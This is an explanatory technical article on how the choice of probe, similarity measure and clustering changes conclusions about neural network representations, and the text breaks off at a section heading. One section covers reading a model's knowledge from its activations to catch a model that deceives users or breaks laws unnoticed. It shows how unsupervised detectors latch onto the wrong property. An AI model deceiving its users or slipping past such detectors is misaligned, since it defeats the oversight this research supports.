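# How the choice of decoder, similarity measure and clustering algorithm affects conclusions about neural network representations

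## What is analysed, and how three analyses of the same activations can differ

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number, called its activation, for a given input. The network's builders choose its design and training data, but training sets the weights that determine the activations, and nobody specifies what any particular unit stands for. Researchers have to work out what happens between input and output from the activations, much as neuroscientists do from brain recordings, and some of the tools researchers use on networks come from neuroscience.

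Most of this work uses one of three kinds of analysis. In decoding, a researcher keeps the network fixed and trains a decoder (or probe), a small model that predicts a labelled property of the input from the activations. The aim is to find out whether the activations suffice to recover that property.

In a similarity comparison, a researcher takes two sets of activations for the same inputs and computes a single number for how alike they are. The second set may come from another network or a brain, or it may be an idealised pattern that the researcher made by hand. The researcher wants to know whether both sets arrange the inputs in the same way.

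In clustering, an algorithm sorts the inputs into groups whose activations lie close together, without using labels for the correct groups. The researcher wants to know which grouping stands out.

A result from decoding, similarity analysis or clustering is not a substitute for a result from the other two, although all three can seem to show what a layer "represents". An example with four inputs and two units is enough to show this.

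### The activation matrix

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a chain of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾, in which each function is one layer and is applied to the output of the layer before. For N inputs, the activations of a layer with D units form a table with N rows and D columns, called the activation matrix. Each row holds all the layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one unit's activations across all the inputs. The set of rows is the layer's representation of those inputs. Geometrically, each unit is an axis and each input is a point, so in a layer of 4,096 units, each input is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

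The matrix itself depends on the researcher's choices. Different inputs give a different matrix from the same layer. A language model also produces a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, so someone has to pick a layer and a position. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) uses the last token of each prompt at layer 24 of the language model Mistral-7B, because decoders had done better in the middle and later layers in preliminary runs. Many comparisons also begin by subtracting each column's mean, a step that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) assumes throughout.

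### Labels, held-out data and distances

Decoding is supervised. The researcher labels every training input, for example as "true" or "false", and training adjusts the decoder's weights to make its predictions match the labels. Clustering is unsupervised, meaning it uses no labels, so it can find categories nobody thought to label. The LessWrong post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* tests whether clustering activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can discover properties that are useful to the model and that humans can interpret. It uses k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups so that they lie as close as possible to their group's mean. Similarity comparison falls between the two, because researchers may use labels to construct a pattern by hand, but the comparison fits no weights to them.

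When there are more units than training inputs, a linear decoder can generally fit any labelling of those inputs, even a random one, so a perfect score on them means very little. Researchers therefore train on some of the labelled inputs and report accuracy on the rest; Laurito and colleagues train on 70% and test on 30%. This helps detect a decoder that has memorised its training set, but not one that relies on a second property correlated with the intended one in both parts of the data.

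Clustering and similarity comparison usually work with distances between points. The squared Euclidean distance between two inputs x and y adds up the squared differences on every axis, (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …, so an axis on which the values spread five times as wide contributes twenty-five times as much. To compare two lists of distances, a researcher can use Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

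where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the two lists. A value of 1 means that the lists lie on one rising straight line, 0 that they have no linear relation, and −1 that one falls in exact step as the other rises.

### Four inputs, two properties

Suppose a layer has two units, and we give the network four inputs, one for each combination of two yes/no properties, A and B. The first unit outputs 5 if A holds and −5 if it doesn't. The second outputs 1 if B holds and −1 if it doesn't.

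| Input | A | B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | no | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | no | yes | −5 | 1 |
| 4 | no | no | −5 | −1 |

A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. For A, the weights (1, 0) give 5, 5, −5, −5, and a threshold of zero classifies all four inputs correctly. For B, the weights (0, 1) give 1, −1, 1, −1, and the same threshold works. Any further input with these properties would produce one of the same four points, so accuracy on held-out inputs would also be perfect. B's smaller values don't reduce accuracy, because the decoder can use a larger weight.

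K-means with two clusters can return only one split. If it splits by A, the cluster means are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and every point is at squared distance 1 from its mean, for a total of 4. If it splits by B, the means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and every point is at squared distance 25, for a total of 100. Pairing diagonally opposite points gives 104, and separating one point from the other three gives about 69. The split by A has by far the lowest total, and its clusters don't separate the points by B.

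For the similarity comparison, take the squared distances between all six pairs of inputs and set them beside two ideal tables. The ideal A table has 0 for a pair that shares the same value of A and 1 for a pair that doesn't; the ideal B table does the same for B. (Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, compares tables of this sort.)

| The pair differs in | Pairs | Squared distance | Ideal A | Ideal B | Squared distance after rescaling |
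|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| A only | 2 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 1 | 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| both | 2 | 100 + 4 = 104 | 1 | 1 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Every row counts twice, and the factor of two cancels, so three values per column are enough. The distances have a mean of 69.33 and deviate from it by −65.33, 30.67 and 34.67. Each ideal table has a mean of 0.67; the deviations are −0.67, 0.33 and 0.33 for A, and 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33 for B. The denominator is the same for both, √(6410.67 × 0.667) = 65.37. Then:

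- for A: (43.56 + 10.22 + 11.56) / 65.37 = 65.33 / 65.37 ≈ 0.999
- for B: (−21.78 − 20.44 + 11.56) / 65.37 = −30.67 / 65.37 ≈ −0.47

The number is negative because the ideal B table puts pairs that differ only in A at distance zero, whereas in this layer they are 100 apart, and because the pairs that differ only in B are the closest of all. It does not mean that B is absent.

Dividing the first unit's activations by 5 makes both axes run from −1 to 1. Standardisation, the common practice of dividing each column by its standard deviation, would do the same here. The squared distances become 4, 4 and 8, with deviations of −1.33, −1.33 and 2.67 from their mean. The correlation for A is (0.89 − 0.44 + 0.89) / √(10.67 × 0.667) = 1.33 / 2.67 = 0.5, and by symmetry it is also 0.5 for B. In k-means, the splits by A and by B now both total 4, so the algorithm's starting point determines which one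 it returns. The decoder still recovers both properties perfectly.

In this example, "does the layer represent B?" can mean three different things. A linear decoder can recover B both before and after the rescaling. The distances between inputs correlate with B at −0.47 before the rescaling and 0.5 after. B is not the most pronounced two-way grouping before the rescaling, but it ties for first afterwards. The rescaling changed two of the three answers without adding or removing any information about B. The example doesn't settle whether anyone should rescale.

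Either version can be justified. If a fully connected layer comes next, its weights can absorb the factor of 5 and leave the network's output unchanged, which suggests that the scale doesn't matter. Kornblith and colleagues reply that networks from different random starting points develop similar directions of large variance, and that scale affects how training proceeds, so a measure that ignores scale loses real information. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation privileges one set of axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream of a language model (the running vector to which each block adds its output). For example, rotating the four points by 45 degrees preserves every distance but gives both columns a variance of 13. Standardisation then divides both columns by the same number, so the correlations stay at 0.999 and −0.47.

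None of this applies to the decoder, because it fits weights. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) draws the same contrast between regression, which estimates a weight for each feature, and RSA in its fixed form, which computes distances over all the supplied features without reweighting them. Fitting weights isn't better in general. In the paper's simulations, regression did better when the responses were a direct linear function of the features, and one form of RSA did better under some of the rules that generated responses from distances.

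### The same disagreement in trained networks

The two-unit layer was not trained, but ordinary training can produce something close to it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks with 32 yes/no inputs to output two properties at once. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reached perfect accuracy on both for held-out inputs. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the layer just before the output, the easy property nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. (In the four-input example the shares are 96% and 4%.) On a plot of the two directions of greatest variance, the inputs formed two clumps according to the easy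 property, and the hard one had no clear influence.

RSA showed the same bias towards the easy property. A network that computed both properties looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In some cases, networks that had learned the same set of hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks that had learned easier ones. Part of this may be a real difference between the networks, because a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another. Training order also matters, since the gap narrowed when the networks learned the hard property first. Lampinen and colleagues also report that some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task shift or reverse the bias, so an analyst can't assume that the weakly represented property is the complicated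 one.

Clustering and decoding also give different results in large image networks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) applied both to the same layers of two image classifiers. The clusters began to agree with the true image classes only at the depth where the decoder's accuracy had already reached its maximum. The clustering method identifies density peaks separated by sparse regions, whereas a decoder can distinguish classes without such gaps. From that depth on, the clusters continued to reveal structure that the decoder's accuracy could not show because it stayed flat.

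In language models, the axes of the activations commonly differ greatly in scale. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to five of 768 units dominated cosine similarity, which compares the angle between two vectors, in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, similarities computed without one unit explained under 3% of the variation in the original similarities. Those units did not dominate the models' predictions to the same degree, and standardising the activations brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity, which is a fair argument for rescaling in that setting.

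The imbalance also appears in models newer than those four. *LastOPD* (2026) measured the average absolute activation of every unit in five language models and found that the largest was 32 to 83 times the median. Researchers have no standard way of dealing with this. *LastOPD* repeats its similarity comparison without the top 1% of units, while *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five units with the highest variance before making any comparisons. Both methods differ from standardising every column, and the three may lead to different conclusions.

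### Reading what a model knows

This matters most to people who want to use activations to check on a model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, use "knowledge" as shorthand for the real-world information encoded in a language model's weights. They point out that the model's statements don't always match this knowledge, since a model may repeat a common misconception or deceive its users. Someone who could read the knowledge off the activations could catch the mismatch. Training a decoder to do this requires labels, and nobody has reliable labels for questions that humans can't answer, or for what the model itself represents as true. Unsupervised methods look attractive because they don't need labels. People who use them hope that the division between true and false will stand out in the activations.

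Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it film reviews, each once with the verdict "positive" attached and once with "negative", and looked for the split between favourable and unfavourable reviews. K-means with two clusters found it, and so did a method that uses only the direction of greatest variance. Then they added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Both methods now sorted the prompts by those two words, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). A linear decoder trained with labels worked well in all of the experiments, so the model still encoded the sentiment of the reviews, but now as property B.

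A more realistic version replaced the random words with a sentence about what a character named Alice thought of the film, and the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion. An investigator with no labels could have mistaken that for the model's own view. These experiments did not test intentions, but the same mistake seems possible there. Two clean clusters named "honest" and "deceptive" may reflect some other difference between the prompts, and failing to find such clusters doesn't show that the distinction is absent.

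Preprocessing also changed the results. On Mistral-7B, with random words in the prompts, Laurito and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.94 for a decoder trained with labels and 0.51 and 0.53 for two unsupervised methods. They then sorted the prompts into clusters and standardised the activations within each cluster, which raised the unsupervised scores to 0.81 and 0.77. The benefit varied with the prompts. When the prompts included Alice's opinion, one method improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the other barely improved, from 0.68 to 0.69. When only the framing of the instructions varied, the extra step made almost no difference.

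The problem remains in later work. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 political statements with a prompt that asked about factual correctness, and most methods picked up political leaning instead. No technique they tried was reliable across their tests. They could tell only because they had correct labels for a held-out test set, which would not exist for the tasks these methods are meant for. A companion post, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised*, gives the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. If the method tracked the wrong property, the failure could stay hidden until it became catastrophic.

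## Decoders of different capacity: what counts as information in a layer

In the four-input example, a linear decoder recovered both A and B, but it can't recover whether they agree, meaning that both hold or neither does. The correct answer is yes for inputs 1 and 4 and no for inputs 2 and 3. A linear decoder answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. Inputs 1 and 4 lie at (5, 1) and (−5, −1), so adding the expression for these two inputs cancels the weighted terms and leaves 2b. Both values can be positive only if b is positive. The same cancellation for inputs 2 and 3 requires b to be zero or negative, so no choice of weights and b gives the correct answer for all four inputs.

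A slightly larger decoder can detect whether A and B agree. It divides the first activation by 5 and adds the second, which gives 2, 0, 0 and −2, and then takes the absolute value. The result is 2 when A and B agree and 0 when they don't. Whether the layer counts as containing information about their agreement therefore depends on which decoders a researcher allows.

### Function families and training rules

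A decoder consists of a function family, which is the set of functions it could compute, and a training rule, which selects one of them from labelled data. For a yes/no label, the usual linear choice is the logistic decoder:

p(yes | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

With more than two labels, the decoder computes softmax(Ax + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A decoder with one hidden layer computes

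softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The absolute value in the example fits this form, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). For a layer with 1,024 units and 45 possible labels, the linear decoder has 46,125 adjustable numbers. The other decoder, with 1,000 hidden units, has 1,070,045.

Training usually adjusts the decoder's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the decoder assigns to the correct label. Researchers often add restraints, such as weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights), dropout (setting random activations to zero during training) or a smaller training set. These restraints change the decoder's effective capacity even when the function family stays the same.

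People may conclude from a decoder's high held-out accuracy that information is present in a layer, that it is easy to extract, or that the network uses it. Presence requires only that some function, however complicated, maps the activations to the label. Ease of extraction requires that the function be simple, or that a decoder can learn it from few examples. Use requires that the network's later computation depend on the property, and testing this requires altering the activations. The dispute over decoder capacity is mostly about presence and ease of extraction.

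### When the decoder learns the task itself

If a layer keeps enough detail to identify every input word, a powerful enough decoder with enough examples can learn any labelling of those words, even one that is irrelevant to the network's task. High accuracy from such a decoder would therefore not be evidence that the network had computed any part of the labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

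"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" studies ELMo, a 2018 language model, on part-of-speech tagging, where every word in a sentence has one of 45 tags, such as "adjective" or "singular noun". In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the decoder has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the decoder's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

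| Decoder | Real tags (%) | Control tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four decoders were almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the decoders with 1,000 hidden units could learn arbitrary tags almost as well, so their 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags but made the decoder much worse at learning arbitrary ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain decoders, did not reliably help.

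The decoders also made different mistakes. The one with 1,000 hidden units often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, and the linear decoder did so far less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger decoder found separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" in ELMo's activations and combined them, rather than finding them already combined.

The simplest decoder isn't always the best choice. In finding which other word each word depends on grammatically, it reached 89.0% accuracy, while the two decoders with hidden layers reached 92.3% and 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang accept that the simplest decoder may be unable to extract some of this syntactic information, and that a researcher might reasonably choose a larger one.

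Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two layers. A linear decoder recovered part of speech slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and the word is a strong clue to its part of speech.

This explanation exposes a weakness in selectivity, because the control score depends on the layer as well as the decoder. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the same linear decoder scored 71.2% on the control task from the first layer and 65.2% from the second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same objection after a similarly surprising result, noting that a representation may help a decoder learn even random labels. Its prompt-based decoder scored 74.48% on a control task, which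 would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

Control tasks remain in use. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for decoder accuracy and describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This description omits that, in the original design, every occurrence of a word shares one label. If each occurrence had its own random label, decoders of every size would score at chance on held-out occurrences.

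*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a specific shortcut. Its decoders predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a decoder could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only usable clue. The paper scores decoders by AUROC, the probability that a decoder ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The real decoders beat this control in all 50 cases at the layers examined, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Beating this control is more informative than beating a generic random labelling, because it rules out a shortcut that the data offer.

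### Why a layer can't hold more than its input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from much the same premise and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They agree that a strong decoder can learn the task from a layer that preserves its input. They deny that this is a reason to use a weaker one. Their argument has four steps:

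1. The information that a representation R holds about a label T is their mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known.
2. A decoder's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T | R). Every decoder therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best-performing decoder gives the tightest one, whatever its size.
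3. Processing can't add information. BERT, the language model they studied, computes its activations from the sentence S alone, so they can't hold more about the label than S does.
4. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. Then the activations can't hold less than S either, and I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S).

If a network gives different sentences different representations, a perfect decoder would measure how well sentences determine their grammatical labels. This is a fact about language, so the result would be the same for any such network. On this view, "the representation encodes the structure" and "the decoder learned the task" are not competing explanations.

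The fourth step assumes that the layer maps different inputs to different points, which is not true of every layer. The two-unit layer maps all inputs that share the same values of A and B to one point, so it loses all other information about the input. The assumption is plausible for BERT, whose activations are long vectors of real numbers, although Pimentel and colleagues set aside the limited precision of actual computers.

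They also object to control tasks directly. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, so maximising selectivity favours decoders that memorise poorly. But people learn words partly by memorising them, and it isn't clear why a decoder should be penalised for doing the same.

Pimentel and colleagues showed experimentally that real decoders can miss information that a perfect decoder would extract. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 decoders and kept the best. In English, decoders reduced the uncertainty about the tags from 3.61 bits to 0.23 using BERT and 0.39 using fastText, a difference of 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. In six languages BERT did no better than fastText, and in Turkish it did worse by 4.2%.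 But BERT's activations can't contain less information than the fastText vector, because they determine the word and therefore its vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the results to finite training data, which limited what even the best of the 50 decoders could learn to extract.

The argument seriously weakens claims that a layer contains a particular property. If a layer keeps its inputs distinct, it contains every property that can be worked out from the input, so finding one there with an unrestricted decoder is not a discovery. The argument is less damaging to Hewitt and Liang's work, because they wanted to know what the network had made available. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that research focus on ease of extraction, which they considered harder to define than the number of layers in a decoder.

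### Measuring ease in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offered a definition based on a communication problem. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a decoder, a label to which the decoder gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is one bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99. But Bob doesn't have the trained decoder, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

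The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels without a decoder, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both then train the same decoder on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | its activations)

where pᵢ is the decoder trained on the first i blocks. The blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on up to 100%. A decoder that predicts well after few examples makes the later blocks cheap.

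The variational code includes the decoder's cost explicitly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, training produces a distribution β, and the total is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

with the expectation taken over weights drawn from β. The first term measures how far β has moved from the prior, so a decoder with many precisely tuned weights is expensive.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a decoder with two hidden layers. The figures below are for the online code. Layer 0 is ELMo's word embedding, before any context is added.

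| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Code length, real / control (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the decoder was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Of ten decoder sizes, eight were more accurate on the random tags at this layer, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real tags. The variational method also removes unneeded hidden units from the decoder. At layer 1, it reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

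Code length was also more stable than accuracy when only the random seed for training changed. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% versus 97.31%) but lower accuracy with another (97.38% versus 97.48%). The difference between the two layers' code lengths stayed large.

This is a good but incomplete answer to the question Pimentel and colleagues left open. Layer 1 is better for part of speech by code length, but layer 2 is better by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Selectivity subtracts the control score, and random tags are harder to learn from layer 2. Subtracting code lengths would also favour layer 2, by 602 kilobits to 419. Ranking the layers still requires deciding whether a layer is better if random tags are harder to learn from it. The code length also depends on the choice of decoder family, and the ten settings all used decoders with one or two hidden layers.

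### The Othello board

The best-known reversal in this area came from changing the labels. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as A4, and learned to predict legal next moves without being given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

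To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained decoders to classify each square as black, white or empty from the 512 activations at a layer. They trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. The linear decoder's lowest error at any layer was 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on a network with random weights. A decoder with one hidden layer reached 1.7%.

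Results from the untrained network are evidence that the larger decoder had not simply learned Othello for itself. There, the decoder's hidden layer lowered the best error only from 26.7% to 25.4%, so the extra capacity helped little without the trained activations. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the weights of the same trained model and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Black discs are therefore "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. They trained a linear decoder for each layer and tested it on 1,000 held-out games. Expressed as error rates, the best results across layers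 were:

| Decoder | Labels | Lowest error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black / white / empty | 25.0 |
| One hidden layer | black / white / empty | 1.3 |
| Linear | mine / yours / empty | 0.4 |

All three rows use the same network. The simplest decoder did better with the new labels than the larger one did with the old labels.

The four-input example explains why. A disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "yours" on an even one, so its colour depends on whether two yes/no properties agree. If the layer encodes each property along its own direction, a linear decoder can't read whether they agree, but a decoder with one hidden layer can. The size of the original error fits this account. A decoder that recognised every empty square but guessed disc colours at random would be wrong on about half of the 47% of squares that are occupied, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear decoders in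 the two studies were wrong on 20.4% and 25.0% at best.

Li and colleagues' measurements were correct, and colour does need a nonlinear decoder. The mistake was to conclude from this that the board representation in general is nonlinear. A linear decoder's failure rules out a linear code only for the labels the researcher chose, and a person looking at an Othello board naturally chooses black and white. A researcher decoding "honest" or "harmful" from a language model has no equivalent of Othello's rules from which to work out better labels.

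Later work supports the relabelling. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained a new eight-layer model and found the same advantage for the new labels. Linear decoding succeeded even in a model with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used different methods on several language models and reports up to 99% accuracy at matching moves to board positions without supervision. Nanda and colleagues also altered the activations along the decoder's directions and saw the predicted moves change to fit the altered board, which is evidence that the model uses the board information as well as that the information is easy to extract.

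### Decoders that survive a change of coordinates

Researchers often choose linear decoders because they are small. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive the choice from a principle. They start with the last step of a network, which multiplies the final activations h by a matrix Λ to produce the output scores. Replacing h with Mh and Λ with ΛM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves every score unchanged. The four-input example contains a simple case of this, the factor of 5 that the next layer could cancel.

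Lee and Kondor prove the converse. If two networks with the same number of final units give identical scores on every input, their final activations must be related by such an M, provided that the activations span the whole space and the matrices have full rank. If the last step also adds constants, the relation can include a shift, h′ = Mh + c. A property that a decoder reads from one network should then be readable from the other by a decoder of the same kind. So for every function f in a decoder family, the family should also contain f(M⁻¹(h′ − c)), which gives the same answers from the second network's activations.

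They also require the family to be simple, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of some finite set of continuous functions. Apart from the trivial family containing only zero, the only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear decoders are degree 1, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of activations. In the four-input layer, the product x₁x₂ is 5, −5, −5 and 5, so its sign solves the agreement problem. When Lee and Kondor embedded the same problem in 64 dimensions, linear decoders scored 0.501, which is chance, and quadratic decoders scored 1.000.

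For 1,024 units and a yes/no label, a linear decoder has 1,025 weights and a full quadratic decoder has 525,825. The larger decoder can overfit, as it did in an experiment on whether a subject and a verb agree in number. The decoders worked from the scores that 30 linear decoders had given to each of the two words, in three Pythia language models. A linear decoder reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, a full quadratic one 0.82 to 0.87, and a restricted quadratic one built around a single product 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic family includes the restricted one, so it should do at least as well if training finds its best member, but it overfitted. Choosing the best-performing decoder, as Pimentel and colleagues advise, therefore doesn't mean choosing the largest.

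The symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and Lee and Kondor say that middle layers, where much decoding takes place, may obey other symmetries. Only the simplicity requirement excludes decoders with a hidden layer, since adding two decoders with 1,000 hidden units each can give one that needs 2,000. These decoders are stable under a change of coordinates, because their first matrix can absorb M and c, so a reader who finds the simplicity requirement too strict can keep them.

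The theorem also concerns only the function family, and the training rule can make a decoder's results depend on the coordinates again. A linear decoder's results are independent of the scale of the activations only if its training rule is too, and weight decay is not. In the four-input layer, a weight of 0.2 on the first unit gives A a score of ±1, while B needs a weight of 1 for the same score. The penalties are 0.04 and 1, so the penalty for B is 25 times as large. Dividing the first unit's activations by 5 makes the two penalties equal.

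### When extra capacity leaves the conclusion alone

Decoder capacity doesn't always matter this much. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models text describing someone standing in a room and turning left or right by multiples of 90 degrees. They trained linear decoders at every layer to recover the direction and angle of each turn, and which way the person was facing afterwards. Accuracy was above 99% in most layers for the direction and angle of the turns, which the text states outright. The facing direction, which a model has to work out by combining the turns, was much harder to decode, though the decoders recovered it better from models trained on images as well as text. In one of those models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose through the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight.

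In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues also tried nonlinear decoders. Accuracy was higher than with linear decoders for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text-only LLaMA2-7B, but Qwen stayed ahead, and its accuracy still rose until layer 20 and then fell. The team kept the linear decoders because the conclusions were the same.

That is reasonable for the conclusions they checked, which compare one model or layer with another. A larger decoder can raise every score without changing the order. Their statement that models struggle to encode the facing direction is less certain, because it depends on how high the scores are, and those did change. The Othello dispute was also about how well a decoder could do, specifically whether a linear one could read the board at all. Comparisons can also be unreliable. The order of the two ELMo layers in accuracy changed with the random seed, and their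 order in selectivity was the reverse of their order in code length.

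## Linear decoders that find different directions for the same property

A linear decoder's weights w define one direction in activation space, and different training rules can produce very different directions from the same labelled data.

### Three rules for choosing a direction

Let μ₊ be the mean activation vector of the inputs that have a property, and μ₋ the mean of those that don't. Let C be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of units varies together among inputs with the same label. Three common rules are:

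- Difference of means: w = μ₊ − μ₋
- Linear discriminant analysis: w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)
- Regularised logistic regression: the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty α‖w‖²

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 averages 0.5 for inputs with the property and −0.5 for the rest, while unit 2 averages zero in both classes. Within each class, each unit's activations follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9, so the units share most of their noise.

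The difference of means is (1, 0), which uses only unit 1. The class means are one standard deviation apart along this direction, and a threshold halfway between them classifies about 69% of inputs correctly. The discriminant is C⁻¹(1, 0) = (5.26, −4.74), the same direction as (1, −0.9). It subtracts 0.9 times unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels most of the shared noise. The class means stay 1 apart, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, and accuracy rises to about 87%. The angle between the two directions is about 42 degrees, with a cosine of 1/√1.81 ≈ 0.74.

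Logistic regression can find a direction between the discriminant and the difference of means. With plenty of data and no penalty, it approaches the discriminant in this example. With a very large penalty, the weights stay so small that every predicted probability is close to 0.5, so each training example affects the weights about equally. If the classes are also the same size, w is roughly (μ₊ − μ₋)/(8α), which is the difference-of-means direction. Adding a constant to the variances in C also moves the discriminant toward that direction, as the middle row of the table shows.

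| Decoder | Direction | Angle from mean difference | Correct, covariance 0.9 | Correct, new data with covariance 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% | 69% |
| Discriminant, 1 added to each variance | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 79% | 68% |
| Discriminant | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 87% | 64% |

The last column shows the results of applying the same weights to inputs where the two units' noise is unrelated. Subtracting unit 2 now adds noise instead of removing it, and the ranking of the decoders reverses.

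### Weights and activation patterns

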